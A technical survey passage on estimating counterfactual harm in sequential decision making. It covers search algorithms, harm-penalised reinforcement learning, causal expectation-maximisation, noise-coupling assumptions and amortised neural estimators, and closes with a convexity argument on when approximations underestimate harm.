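After an episode has ended, one can ask which changes to at most $k$ of the agent's actions would have led to a better result. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) gives a fast algorithm for this problem when the number of states is finite. The algorithm includes the number of changes made so far in the state.

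Let $W_r(s,c)$ be the best average reward that the last $r$ steps could have brought, starting from state $s$ with $c$ changes still allowed. If the agent actually took action $a^{\mathrm{obs}}$ at that point, then

$$W_r(s,c)=\max\begin{cases}R(s,a^{\mathrm{obs}})+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a^{\mathrm{obs}})\,W_{r-1}(s',c)\\[4pt]\max_{a\neq a^{\mathrm{obs}}}\big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{r-1}(s',c-1)\big]\end{cases}$$

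The first line keeps the recorded action and the second uses up one change. $\tilde P$ is the probability of each move after abduction, which updates the distribution of the noise using the recorded episode. The algorithm takes about $n^2mTk$ operations. With the earlier figures and three changes, that is 600 million, compared with $10^{20}$ possible action sequences. To obtain $\tilde P$, Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed the Gumbel-max model, a causal model that the transition probabilities alone can't confirm.

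The method was applied to records of 73 people who had received therapy for depression. The model had five levels of severity and eleven possible session themes. For 20% of patients, changing up to three themes would have improved the average outcome by more than 3%, so most of the therapists' choices were nearly optimal under the model.

The problem becomes NP-hard when states are continuous, as blood pressure is. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) proves this by reducing the partition problem to it. The partition problem asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In a simplified illustration, the state is a running total, each action adds or subtracts the next number on the list, and the final reward is highest when the total is zero. Finding the best sequence of actions then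 solves the partition problem. Dynamic programming is fast when many sequences lead to the same state, because it solves for that state only once. It loses this advantage with continuous states, because nearly every sequence leads to a different state.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore used A\* search, which explores the most promising sequences first and discards those that can't beat the best one. To rule sequences out, it needs an upper limit on the reward still available from each state. They derived this limit by assuming that similar patients who receive the same treatment under the same noise will develop similarly. In tests on intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 25 possible treatments at each of 12 steps, more than three million sequences differed from the recorded one in at most three places. The search did only as much work as checking about 7,355 sequences, but in the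 worst case it has to check them all.

These searches are relevant to definitions of harm that compare an action with every alternative, such as Beckers and colleagues' definition. If the default policy is fixed, no search is needed, and the usual three steps are enough to judge a past episode.

### A penalty at every step

A planner can avoid considering pairs of worlds by judging each step separately, as Li, Wu and Shi (2026) do in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate their aim with four patients who each choose between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to one quarter.

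For a patient in state $x$, the harm rate of action $a$ is the probability that its immediate outcome is worse than that of a reference action $a'$. The adjusted reward subtracts this rate, multiplied by a weight $\beta$:

$$R_t(a)=Y_t(a)-\beta\,\Pr\big(Y_t(a)<Y_t(a')\mid X_t=x\big)$$

A variant penalises the expected size of the loss instead. Either penalty depends only on the current state and action, so the planner can include it in the ordinary reward without adding states.

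Because the data don't determine the coupling, Li and colleagues assume that, for patients in the same state, the two outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation $\rho$ that the user chooses. Suppose the outcome has mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ under the action, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ under the reference action. The harm rate is then

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

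where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two outcomes. The method has two stages. In the first, regressions on past records estimate the means and variances, and the formula turns them into a penalty for each recorded action. The second stage applies fitted Q-iteration, a standard learning method, to the adjusted records. It repeatedly fits a function that predicts the long-run reward of each action in each state. The researchers ran everything on one Apple computer with 18 GB of memory.

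They prove a limit on the regret, which is how far the learned policy's long-run adjusted reward falls short of the best possible. The limit depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. Writing $L$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, the regret is with high probability at most

$$\mathcal R_n=2L^2\left[\frac{2\sqrt d}{\lambda_0}\,\epsilon_n+\frac{C\kappa\,LMd}{\lambda_0}\cdot\frac{\log n}{\sqrt n}+(M+\beta)\,\gamma^K\right]$$

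The first term in the brackets comes from the error $\epsilon_n$ in the estimated harm rates, the second from having only $n$ records, and the third from stopping after $K$ rounds of fitting. $M$ is the largest possible outcome, $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action, and $\lambda_0$ measures how well the records cover them. $C$ is a constant and $\kappa$ sets the confidence level. At $\gamma=0.9$, the value used in the experiments, $L$ is 10, so $L^2$ multiplies every term in the brackets by 100.

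The first term seems to lack a factor of $\beta$. An error in the harm rate changes the adjusted reward by $\beta$ times that error, but the proof bounds the change by $\epsilon_n$ alone. The theorem requires the long-run reward to be a linear function of the features, while the experiments used a neural network.

A second theorem concerns harm itself. It assumes that states in which the best action is only slightly better than the next best are rare, and a number $\alpha$ measures how rare. The long-run harm of the learned policy then differs from that of the ideal policy by at most a constant times

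$$\big((1-\gamma)\mathcal R_n\big)^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

If $\alpha=1$, this is a square root, so reducing the possible difference in harm tenfold requires reducing the regret a hundredfold. The ideal policy is the one that best balances outcome against harm for the chosen $\beta$, so it may do considerable harm if $\beta$ is small. Both theorems treat the assumed correlation as correct.

### Results in simulation and on HIV data

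In the simulations, 1,000 people went through 20 steps with two possible actions at each. When the equations were linear, the penalty reduced the average outcome by less than 2%, from 2.304 to 2.264, and average harm by 44%, from 0.126 to 0.070. The figure captions give $\beta$ as 0.5 for these results, but the more detailed tables list them under 0.1. At 0.5, the average outcome is 1.712, about a quarter lower than without the penalty, and average harm is 0.043.

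Raising $\beta$ further to 0.9 reduces the outcome to 0.981, which is worse than choosing at random, and leaves harm at 0.043. The remaining harm is odd, because a policy that always takes the reference action does no harm by definition, so a heavy enough penalty should reduce harm to zero. The printed formula for average harm may explain it, because it adds up the losses that the non-reference action would cause at every step, whichever action the policy takes. If the code does the same, the simulations partly measure which states a policy reaches rather than the harm it does there.

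Li and colleagues also used a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 monthly measurements each. They grouped the drugs into four combinations, took one as the reference, and estimated how each policy would have performed by reweighting the records. The policy learned without a harm penalty had an outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. The table gives the same two measures for the harm-averse policies.

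| Penalty weight | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.324; 0.122 | 5.317; 0.126 | 5.701; 0.130 |
| 5 | 5.112; 0.081 | 5.085; 0.109 | 5.246; 0.113 |
| 7 | 5.095; 0.065 | 4.901; 0.065 | 5.066; 0.077 |

Harm falls by about half at a weight of 3 and by 58% to 76% at the higher weights, while the outcome falls by 6% to 19%. The policy recorded in the data did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383.

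The policy learned without a penalty has a harm rate of 0.268 at every assumed correlation. Its training ignores harm, so the policy should stay the same, but its estimated harm should change with the correlation. For example, if a drug is better than the reference by half a standard deviation on average and both outcomes are equally variable, the formula gives a harm rate of 36% at a correlation of 0, 31% at 0.5 and zero at 1. The reported figures for random choice and the recorded policy are also constant. Li and colleagues don't explain this, but they probably scored all three policies once, at a single correlation. If they scored the harm-averse policies at the correlation used in training, at most one column of the table can be fairly compared with 0.268.

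### Losses that arrive late and losses that are repaid

Judging each step separately can miss harm completely. Suppose treatment 2 silently damages allergic patients' livers instead of killing them at once, and these patients die in the second month whatever the doctor does then. The per-step harm is zero in the first month, because nobody feels worse than they would have untreated. It is also zero in the second month, because the reference action would not save these patients either. Yet 10% of patients die who would have lived without the drug.

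The deaths lower the planner's long-run reward, but both treatments save 80% of patients and neither incurs a penalty. The planner is therefore indifferent between them at any value of $\beta$. Measuring harm over the whole episode would distinguish them, since that harm is 0.1 for treatment 2 and zero for treatment 1.

Measuring harm per step can also register harm when the whole episode has none. Suppose an operation gives every patient a painful first month worth 2 and a good second month worth 9, while each month without it is worth 5. Every patient is better off with the operation, by 11 to 10, so the whole-episode harm is zero, but the per-step loss in the first month is 3. If the planner penalises the size of that loss and ignores discounting, the operation scores $11-3\beta$ against 10 without it, so the planner rejects it whenever $\beta$ is above one third.

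Whether the painful month should count is partly a moral question. The words "on balance" in the counterfactual comparative account favour judging the whole episode. Someone who thinks that later benefits can't make up for severe pain might prefer to count each month separately.

### Looking ahead from each state

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) train simulated vehicles to avoid collisions, using a comparison that can detect delayed losses without tracking a second world through the whole episode. At each state a vehicle reaches, they measure how much its worst future violation of a safety limit exceeds the worst that would have occurred if a default policy, such as braking, had taken over from that state with the same noise. In the liver example, making this kind of comparison when the doctor chooses the drug would include the later deaths.

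The method addresses a problem with ordinary safety constraints. A vehicle may reach a state where a crash is unavoidable, and a constraint that penalises every crash can never be satisfied there. The training algorithm then keeps raising the penalty, which makes learning unstable. A harm constraint penalises only violations that the default policy would have avoided or made less severe.

To save time, Vaskov and colleagues simulate the default policy for only four or five steps from each state. A learned function then supplies the policy's average result from the last simulated state onward, so the method misses differences between individual cases that emerge later. The extra computation increased training time by 5% for a rover on a track with uncertain grip and by 25% for a lorry parking a trailer. They warn that the increase could be significant if simulation is computationally demanding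 or the comparison has to run over a long period.

Vaskov and colleagues also tested a simpler constraint, which compares the average results of the two policies and so doesn't need shared noise. They trained vehicles with two versions of each constraint, one that limits the size of the violation and one that limits its probability. The table shows how often the vehicles caused harm.

| Constraint | Rover | Lorry |
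|---|---|---|
| Average results, size | 5% | 14% |
| Average results, probability | 3% | 18% |
| Harm, size | 5% | 11% |
| Harm, probability | 2% | 17% |

Two earlier methods caused harm in 6% and 9% of rover runs and in 18% and 20% of lorry runs. The counterfactual comparison therefore did best in each task, but it beat comparing averages by at most three percentage points. The simulator also gave the researchers the exact noise at every step, whereas a vehicle on a real road would have to estimate its grip.

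## How do approximate and amortised methods estimate counterfactuals?

Outside a simulator, a planner cannot observe the noise directly. It can search for causal models that fit its data and compare the harm each implies. It can also add an assumption strong enough to determine a single answer, or train a neural network in advance on simulated cases that include both the actual and counterfactual outcomes.

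### Sampling models that fit the data

Causal expectation-maximisation, the method of Zaffalon and colleagues, estimates the range of possible answers without solving the optimisation problem exactly. It starts from the structural equations (or the full list of response functions) and a set of records. Only the noise distribution is missing, and the method finds candidates for it by repeated fitting:

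1. Choose a noise distribution at random.
2. For each record, use the current distribution to calculate how probable each noise value is. This step is abduction.
3. Average those probabilities over all the records, and take the average as the new noise distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model, stops rising.
5. Compare the result with the highest likelihood that any model could reach, which follows from the frequencies in the data. Discard the run if it falls short.
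6. Answer the counterfactual question in the finished model, for example with a twin network.
7. Start again from another random distribution. After many runs, report the lowest and highest answers.

If $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the records and $P_t(u)$ is the current probability of noise value $u$, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$P_{t+1}(u)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_t(u\mid v_i)$$

In the trial of treatment 2, suppose half of the patients received the drug and the first guess gives a 25% share to each of the four response types (saved, harmed, lives either way, dies either way). A patient who died on the drug initially counts as half "harmed" and half "dies either way". The harmed share is 17.5% after one round and 13.8% after two, and it settles at 10%. If the first guess is instead 40% harmed, 40% saved and 10% for each of the other types, the harmed share settles at about 18.5%. Both finished models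 reproduce the trial's survival rates exactly.

Together the two runs give a range of 10% to 18.5%, while the true range is zero to 20%. The method always produces an inner approximation, a range that never extends past the true limits, because every answer comes from a model that fits the data. Further runs can widen the range, but the highest harm found may still be too low.

Each run needs only ordinary inference in a fully specified model, and the planner can do the runs in parallel. The planner therefore avoids solving the polynomial program, but inference can still be slow if the model has a large treewidth.

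### When to stop, and how accurate the range is

Suppose $k$ runs have given answers between $a$ and $b$, a range of width $L=b-a$. Zaffalon and colleagues calculate the probability that neither end is off by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of that width, and they stop when the probability is high enough. If the answers spread evenly over the true range, and the range doesn't cover nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1, the probability is about

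$$1+(1+2\epsilon)^{2-k}-2(1+\epsilon)^{2-k}$$

With 20 runs, there is a 96% chance that both ends are within a quarter of the width. It takes 41 runs to have a 95% chance that both are within a tenth.

When every run gives the same answer, the data probably determine it uniquely. After $k$ identical runs, the confidence in this is $1+9/3^k-8/2^k$, which is 98.5% for nine runs. *Causal Expectation-Maximisation* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) stated that six identical runs were enough for 95% confidence, but this later formula gives 89%.

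In practice, the answers may not be spread evenly, so the full stopping rule fits a beta distribution, which is a more flexible curve, to the answers found so far. This helps when the answers cluster, but no fitted curve can reveal a part of the range that random starts almost never reach.

The main test used 101 randomly generated causal models with 5 to 19 variables. It estimated the share of cases in which a given cause makes the difference to a given effect, a quantity with the same form as a harm rate. With fewer than 200 runs, the typical error in the limits of the range of possible answers was below a tenth of the range's width for most models. Exact limits were available only for small models of a restricted kind. For the rest, the researchers approximated the true limits by running the same algorithm more than 300 times and slightly widening the resulting range, so the test could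 miss a region that the algorithm never finds.

A comparison with exact ranges on a well-known medical network is more reassuring. After 71 runs, the estimated range for smoking as a cause of breathlessness was 0.24 to 0.51, while the exact range was 0.23 to 0.53. For the other four causes, the estimated and exact ranges agreed to two decimal places.

Zaffalon and colleagues also studied where terminally ill cancer patients die. Most patients want to die at home, but most die in institutions. In the model, place of death had four yes-or-no causes and therefore 65,536 response functions, too many for the exact method. Using 160 runs that took 75 minutes in total, the researchers estimated that home assistance determines whether a patient dies at home in 30% to 31% of cases, compared with 3% to 10% for making the patient aware that death is near. They had no access to the original patient data,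 so they generated records from a published network.

Mangili, Antonucci and Cabañas de Paz (2026), in *Causal Modelling of Support Interventions for Student Competency Assessment*, applied the method to 109 schoolchildren. Each child gave a tutor spoken instructions for copying 12 coloured patterns, and could ask for a blank grid to point at or for a view of the tutor's work. Experts wrote the equations that connect skill, help and luck to the result. The researchers then fitted the set of compatible models once, so each new question needed only inference on that set.

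Some answers were precise, while others were wide ranges. One child had described a pattern in the most advanced way with the help of the blank grid, and under every compatible model the child would have done so without it. On another pattern, the probability that seeing the tutor's work would have raised the same child to the most advanced level could be anywhere from 0 to 0.76. In one group-level question, the probability that one more level of skill would have been enough ranged from 0.11 to 0.95. The precise answers depend on the experts' equations, and Mangili and colleagues do not claim that their counterfactual estimates are correct.

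### Assumptions that give a single answer

A planner can avoid sampling altogether by assuming more about the noise. The simplest assumption is additive noise:

$$Y=f(a,x)+U$$

Having seen outcome $y$ under action $a$, the planner subtracts $f(a,x)$ to recover the noise and adds the prediction for the default action. The counterfactual outcome is therefore

$$Y_{\bar a}=y+f(\bar a,x)-f(a,x)$$

which takes two evaluations of one function. Data can refute part of this assumption, because it implies that outcomes vary by the same amount under every action. But they can't confirm that a patient's noise stays the same. Suppose a quality-of-life score averages 10 without treatment and 11 with it, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Under additive noise, everyone gains one point and nobody is harmed. If the noise enters with a plus sign for untreated patients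 and a minus sign for treated ones, a trial gives the same results, but the treatment harms 40% of patients.

A weaker assumption is that each case has a single noise value and that outcomes never fall as it increases:

$$u<u'\;\Rightarrow\;f(a,x,u)\le f(a,x,u')\quad\text{for every action }a$$

People then keep their rank. Someone at the 30th percentile of treated patients would also have been at the 30th percentile of untreated ones. For continuous outcomes, with $F_a$ giving the share of patients at or below each outcome under action $a$, the answer is

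$$Y_{\bar a}=F_{\bar a}^{-1}\big(F_a(y)\big)$$

For treatment 2, the more robust half of patients would survive untreated and the most robust 80% would survive on the drug. The drug would therefore harm nobody, although the true harm rate is 10%.

Outcomes that fall into categories, such as stages of a disease, need a different rule. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed one in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), and Tsirtsis and colleagues later used it for their therapy records. Let $p_k(a,x)$ be the probability of category $k$. The model is

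$$Y=\arg\max_k\big\{\log p_k(a,x)+G_k\big\}$$

where each $G_k$ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution. This distribution makes category $k$ win with probability exactly $p_k$. The assumption is that the same numbers $G_k$ apply under every action. To answer a counterfactual question, the planner samples values of $G_k$ that would have produced the observed category, then finds the winner under the other action.

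The outcome can change from $k$ to $j$ only if the new action multiplies the probability of $j$ by more than it multiplies the probability of $k$. Moving from treatment 2 to no treatment multiplies the probability of survival by 0.625 and that of death by 2.5, so a patient who died on the drug would also have died without it, and estimated harm is again zero. A trial can't test this either, because drawing fresh values of $G_k$ for each action would leave every survival rate unchanged but raise the harm rate to 10%.

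Copulas let the analyst choose the strength of the link between the two outcomes. A copula is a function $C$ that joins two separate distributions into a joint one:

$$P(Y_a\le y,\;Y_{\bar a}\le y^*\mid x)=C\big(F_a(y),F_{\bar a}(y^*)\big)$$

The Gaussian copula has one adjustable number, the correlation $\rho$. Li and colleagues' penalty uses this copula with normally distributed outcomes. The table applies the copula to treatment 2, modelling survival as a hidden health score above a threshold.

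| Assumed correlation | Harm rate of treatment 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% |
| 0 | 10% |
| −1 | 20% |

All four rows fit the hospital's trial equally well. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* that observational data give at best a conservative bound on the correlation, and that any choice within the bound is a guess that more data won't improve. They add that even the true correlation is not generally enough. A prediction also reflects uncertainty about the average outcome under each action, and $\rho$ doesn't describe how errors in those two averages are related.

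An analyst can at least report results for several correlations, as Li and colleagues did. But they left out negative correlations, which would arise if the patients who do best without a drug tended to do worst on it.

### Networks that infer the noise

For complicated outcomes such as medical images, nobody can write down the equations, and abduction requires searching through a huge number of possible noise values. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) replaces each equation with a neural network designed to make abduction fast.

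One design is a normalising flow, a network that can run in both directions. Forwards, it turns noise and a variable's causes into an outcome. Backwards, it recovers the noise from the outcome in a single pass:

$$y=f_\theta(u;\text{causes}),\qquad u=f_\theta^{-1}(y;\text{causes})$$

To keep the process reversible, every step has to work with data as large as the original, which makes flows slow for big images. The alternative design adds an encoder, a second network that takes the observed case and outputs a probability distribution over a shorter noise code $z$. During training, the two networks together maximise

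$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid y,\text{causes})}\big[\log p(y\mid z,\text{causes})\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y,\text{causes})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards codes from which the other network can rebuild the case. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to keep the codes close to the assumed noise distribution $p(z)$. This is amortised inference, because the computationally intensive search happens once, during training, and each later case takes one pass through the encoder.

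According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the approach requires a fully specified causal model with no hidden confounding. Training the networks on ordinary data also doesn't remove the need for an untestable assumption. A continuous, reversible function of one noise variable either always rises or always falls. If the flow rises under every action, it preserves ranks, as in the quantile formula above. A flow that rises under treatment and falls under the default could fit the same data but give different counterfactuals.

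### Learning from simulated pairs

A simulator can supply the outcomes of the same case under two actions, which real data never contain. Stumpf and Quinzan trained a network directly on such pairs in *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (October 2026). Their Counterfactual Graph Neural Process takes 100 records from a system, the full record of one case, and a new value for one variable. It predicts what the other variables would have been in that case, without using a causal diagram.

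It is a graph neural network, which represents each variable as a node and repeatedly passes information between connected nodes. Its calculation has three stages:

1. Within each of the 100 records, every variable exchanges information with every other. The network then condenses the results into one summary per variable.
2. It combines each summary with the value that the variable had in the case of interest.
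3. It builds a second copy of the variables for the imagined world, links each to its original, and passes information through both copies. The arrangement resembles a twin network without explicit noise variables.

For each variable, the network outputs a mixture of three normal distributions. Training maximises the probability of the true simulated counterfactual under that mixture. The time for one prediction grows linearly with the number of records and at most quadratically with the number of variables, and it does not depend on treewidth.

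Stumpf and Quinzan tested the network on seven simulated benchmarks. Three came from a model with three variables, three from a model with five, and one from an invented loan model with seven variables, including age, income and savings. Each benchmark had 50,000 pairs, and just over half were used for training. The rival methods received the same pairs, and most also received the true causal diagram. The table gives the mean squared error in millionths.

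| Benchmark | New network | Best rival | New network, trained on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, linear | 3.0 | 15.6 | 7,440 |
| Three variables, nonlinear | 1.4 | 10.2 | 9,170 |
| Three variables, non-additive noise | 41 | 86 | 2,260 |
| Five variables, linear | 1.7 | 5.2 | 1,310 |
| Five variables, nonlinear | 4.6 | 15.5 | 1,550 |
| Five variables, non-additive noise | 204 | 1,370 | 2,620 |
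| Loan | 66 | 104 | 10,330 |

In the first two columns of figures, the network's errors are 1.6 to 7 times lower than those of the best competing method. But this training requires a simulator of the system. A planner with such a simulator already has the equations and the noise distribution, so the network can save it time on individual cases but can't supply missing information about the system.

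The last column is closer to the position of a planner facing an unfamiliar system, because the researchers trained the network on 7,350 random causal models and then applied it to the benchmarks without further training. The errors were 13 to about 6,400 times larger, but still lower on every benchmark than those of methods fitted separately to each set of 100 records. On the loan benchmark, the margin was only 3%.

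On the loan benchmark, a simple rule that copies the applicant's actual values and changes only the variable in question has an error of 14,300. The error of the network trained on other models is 28% lower. On the five-variable benchmark with non-additive noise, the network's error is 31% lower than that of a rule that always predicts the average effect of the intervention.

In a separate test, Stumpf and Quinzan trained the network on random models with 10 variables and applied it to models with up to 30. It beat the strongest competing method in 10 of 35 comparisons, while versions retrained for each size did so in 25. These tests used backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation and change the noise to produce the new value. The harm formula instead uses counterfactuals that keep the noise and override an equation, so success on these tests is weak evidence that the network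 would estimate harm well.

On one H100 graphics processor, the network took 32 seconds on the loan benchmark, compared with about 5 seconds for two rival methods and 115 for a third. On chest X-rays, it took 48 seconds, compared with 4 for one rival method and 6,032 for another. These appear to be training times, and the paper doesn't report the time per question, which matters more for a planner that has to choose quickly.

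### Prior-fitted networks

A prior-fitted network is a similar tool that learns to analyse whole datasets. Its designers write a program that generates random causal models, called the prior, and simulate a dataset from each. The network learns to predict an answer from the dataset alone. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) gives the standard training objective, which in simplified form is to minimise

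$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M\sim\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{D,x,y\sim\mathcal M}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the prior, $D$ is a dataset from model $\mathcal M$, and $q_\theta$ is the network's prediction for a new case $x$ with outcome $y$. A perfectly trained network would average over all the models in the prior, giving more weight to those that fit $D$ better. Once trained, the network does this for a new dataset in one pass.

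Several groups have adapted the idea to causal questions. *Do-PFN* (2025) learns the effects of actions from a broad mixture of causal models, many of which can't be distinguished using ordinary data. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) instead uses a prior whose assumptions make the answer identifiable.

These networks don't provide what the harm formula needs. Danisman and colleagues point out that most of them, including Do-PFN, learn one outcome per simulated person and so treat a person's two outcomes as independent. Assuming independence gives a harm rate of 10% for both treatments, because their survival rates are the same. That happens to be correct for treatment 2, but the true rate for treatment 1 is zero. The second 2025 network predicts the difference between the two outcomes, which allows for a link between them, but it doesn't predict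 the outcomes themselves.

In November 2026, Danisman and colleagues proposed training on both outcomes at once, with each pair generated from the same noise. The network then predicts a joint distribution, from which one could calculate harm. If the original output divides the range of outcomes into $K$ intervals, a joint output with the same detail has $K^2$ cells. To keep the amount of computation similar, they used a coarser grid with about $\sqrt K$ intervals for each outcome. They report better estimates of treatment effects and their uncertainty in most tests, on synthetic, partly synthetic and real data.

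Joint training replaces an assumption of independence with whatever links the simulated models contain. It can't recover a link that the data leave open.

In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) trained a network to express that ambiguity. When the observed variables have finitely many values, their prior gives some probability to every causal diagram and every distribution over response functions. The network returns a distribution over possible answers. They prove that the span of this distribution approaches the true range, given enough data and a sufficiently capable, well-trained network.

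A test compared the network with Gibbs sampling, an older method that draws compatible models one after another. With 100 records, both methods' intervals always contained the true range. The network's intervals had an average width of 0.67 and took 9 milliseconds, while those from Gibbs sampling averaged 0.71 and took 1.1 seconds. The test involved only two yes-or-no variables, a case for which exact formulas already exist.

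### Errors in the calculation and errors in the model

A trained network can be wrong because it calculates badly or because its training simulations don't resemble the world. The amortisation gap is the difference between the network's answer and the one an exact calculation would give from the same prior and data. Longer training or a larger network can reduce this gap. Any difference between the exact calculation and the truth comes from limited data or the assumed models.

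Stumpf and Quinzan measured these differences in a two-variable model simple enough for them to calculate the ideal answer by hand. As the number of records rose from 5 to 250, the KL divergence between the network's prediction and the ideal one fell from 0.13 to 0.06, and the prediction's divergence from the true counterfactual distribution fell from 0.34 to 0.07. With 250 records, most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the network's calculation. The test cases came from the same family of models as the training cases, so the experiment couldn't detect an error in the prior.

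*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes how a mismatch between the prior and the process that generated the data can distort estimates in a way that resembles hidden confounding. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) notes that an unsuitable causal prior can leave an estimate biased even with unlimited data.

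For counterfactuals, the choice of prior matters even when every model in it predicts the data perfectly. Stumpf and Quinzan give an example in which $X_0$ affects $X_1$ through

$$X_1=aX_0+s(X_0)\big[\cos(\lambda\varphi(X_0))\,W_1+\sin(\lambda\varphi(X_0))\,W_2\big]$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are independent standard normal noise, and $s$ and $\varphi$ are known functions. The spread of $X_1$ is the same for every $\lambda$ because the squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1. If $\lambda=0$, only $W_1$ matters, and one observation is enough to determine exactly what a different $X_0$ would have produced. If $\lambda$ is positive, the mixture of $W_1$ and $W_2$ changes with $X_0$, so that outcome remains uncertain. Unlimited records and experiments would determine $a$ but not $\lambda$. A network trained on many values of $\lambda$ would average over them in the proportions its designers chose.

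A network can also be overconfident when it has too little data at the time of use. Given one record instead of the 100 used in training, Stumpf and Quinzan's network produced 90% intervals that contained the true value only 10% to 35% of the time.

None of these papers reports accuracy separately for the cases in which someone would have been better off under the other action. Stumpf and Quinzan average squared errors over all variables and cases, Bellot and Dhir average over all questions, and Zaffalon and colleagues measure errors at the ends of a range. A predictor can do well on average and still miss every rare harm. Suppose a drug kills one in every 1,000 patients, and those patients would have lived without it. A predictor that gets everyone else's untreated outcome right but wrongly predicts that those patients would have died anyway would be 99.9% accurate and detect no harm.

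Something similar happened when Stumpf and Quinzan trained versions of their X-ray network with one patient attribute left out. The patient's apparent sex stayed the same in at least 95% of cases when they asked for a change to another attribute, but at most about 4% of images showed the other sex when they asked for it, barely more than if the network had copied the original image.

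## Do cheap approximations underestimate harm?

Some approximations underestimate harm and others overestimate it, and a short derivation usually shows which. A planner that underestimates harm may hurt people without incurring any penalty, while one that overestimates it may withhold actions that would have helped. Except where noted, the planner here knows the distribution of outcomes under each action, so any error comes from how it links or samples the actual and counterfactual outcomes.

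### Predicting a single outcome

The method that needs the least computation predicts one counterfactual outcome per person and subtracts the actual one. Suppose someone has a utility of 10 and would have had either 0 or 18 under the default action, with equal chances. The method predicts the average, 9, which is less than 10, so its estimate of harm is zero. But there is a 50% chance that the person lost 8, so the true expected harm is 4.

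An average prediction can never err in the other direction. The function $\max\{0,z\}$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Jensen's inequality, a standard result, says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. If $U$ is a person's utility under the action and $\bar U$ is the same person's utility under the default, then

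$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\bar U-U\}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\mathbb{E}[\bar U\mid U]-U\}\big]\;\ge\;\max\{0,\mathbb{E}[\bar U]-\mathbb{E}[U]\}$$

The left side is the true expected harm. The middle replaces each counterfactual outcome with its average, given what actually happened, and the right side compares only the overall averages. For treatment 2 the three values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The first two are equal because a patient who died could not have done worse untreated, so no possible gains offset the possible losses. The third is 0 because the drug raises survival on average.

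Checking average utilities won't reveal the error, because the method gets the average effect right. In the example with utilities of 0 and 18, the true expected benefit is 5 and the true expected harm is 4, while the method predicts a benefit of 1 and no harm. Benefit minus harm is 1 in both calculations.

A method that predicts the most likely outcome instead of the average can underestimate or overestimate harm. Half of the patients who die on treatment 2 would have lived untreated. If that share were slightly below half, the method would predict that all of them would have died anyway and estimate no harm. If it were slightly above half, the method would attribute every death to the drug and estimate a harm of 0.2, about twice the true figure.

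Sampling several counterfactual outcomes for each person avoids both problems. Richens and colleagues suggest this for brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. A trained network would generate samples of how a patient's scan might look without the disease, and a second model would estimate the patient's healthy years of life from each scan. Averaging the shortfalls in healthy years over the samples gives the harm done by the disease. Averaging the healthy years before subtracting could underestimate the harm but would never overestimate it.

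### Assuming that people keep their rank

Additive-noise models and some normalising flows get a single value for expected harm by assuming that each person's outcome would have the same rank under every action. Among all the couplings that fit the outcome distributions, this assumption gives the least expected harm.

The proof again uses convexity. Take two patients with utilities $u_1\le u_2$ under the action, and two utilities $v_1\le v_2$ to assign to them under the default. Matching by rank gives differences of $v_1-u_1$ and $v_2-u_2$. The crossed match gives $v_2-u_1$ and $v_1-u_2$. Both pairs have the same sum, but the crossed differences are further apart, since $v_2-u_1$ is the largest of the four and $v_1-u_2$ the smallest. Moving two numbers apart without changing their sum can't reduce the total of a convex function, so

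$$\max\{0,v_1-u_1\}+\max\{0,v_2-u_2\}\;\le\;\max\{0,v_2-u_1\}+\max\{0,v_1-u_2\}$$

For example, suppose the utilities are 0 and 10 under the action and 5 and 12 under the default. Matching by rank gives losses of 5 and 2, or 7 in total. The crossed match gives one patient a loss of 12 and the other a gain of 5, so the total harm is 12.

We can turn any pairing of equally likely cases into the ranked pairing by uncrossing two cases at a time, and no step increases the total harm. Many equally likely cases can approximate a continuous distribution as closely as we like, so the result also holds for continuous distributions.

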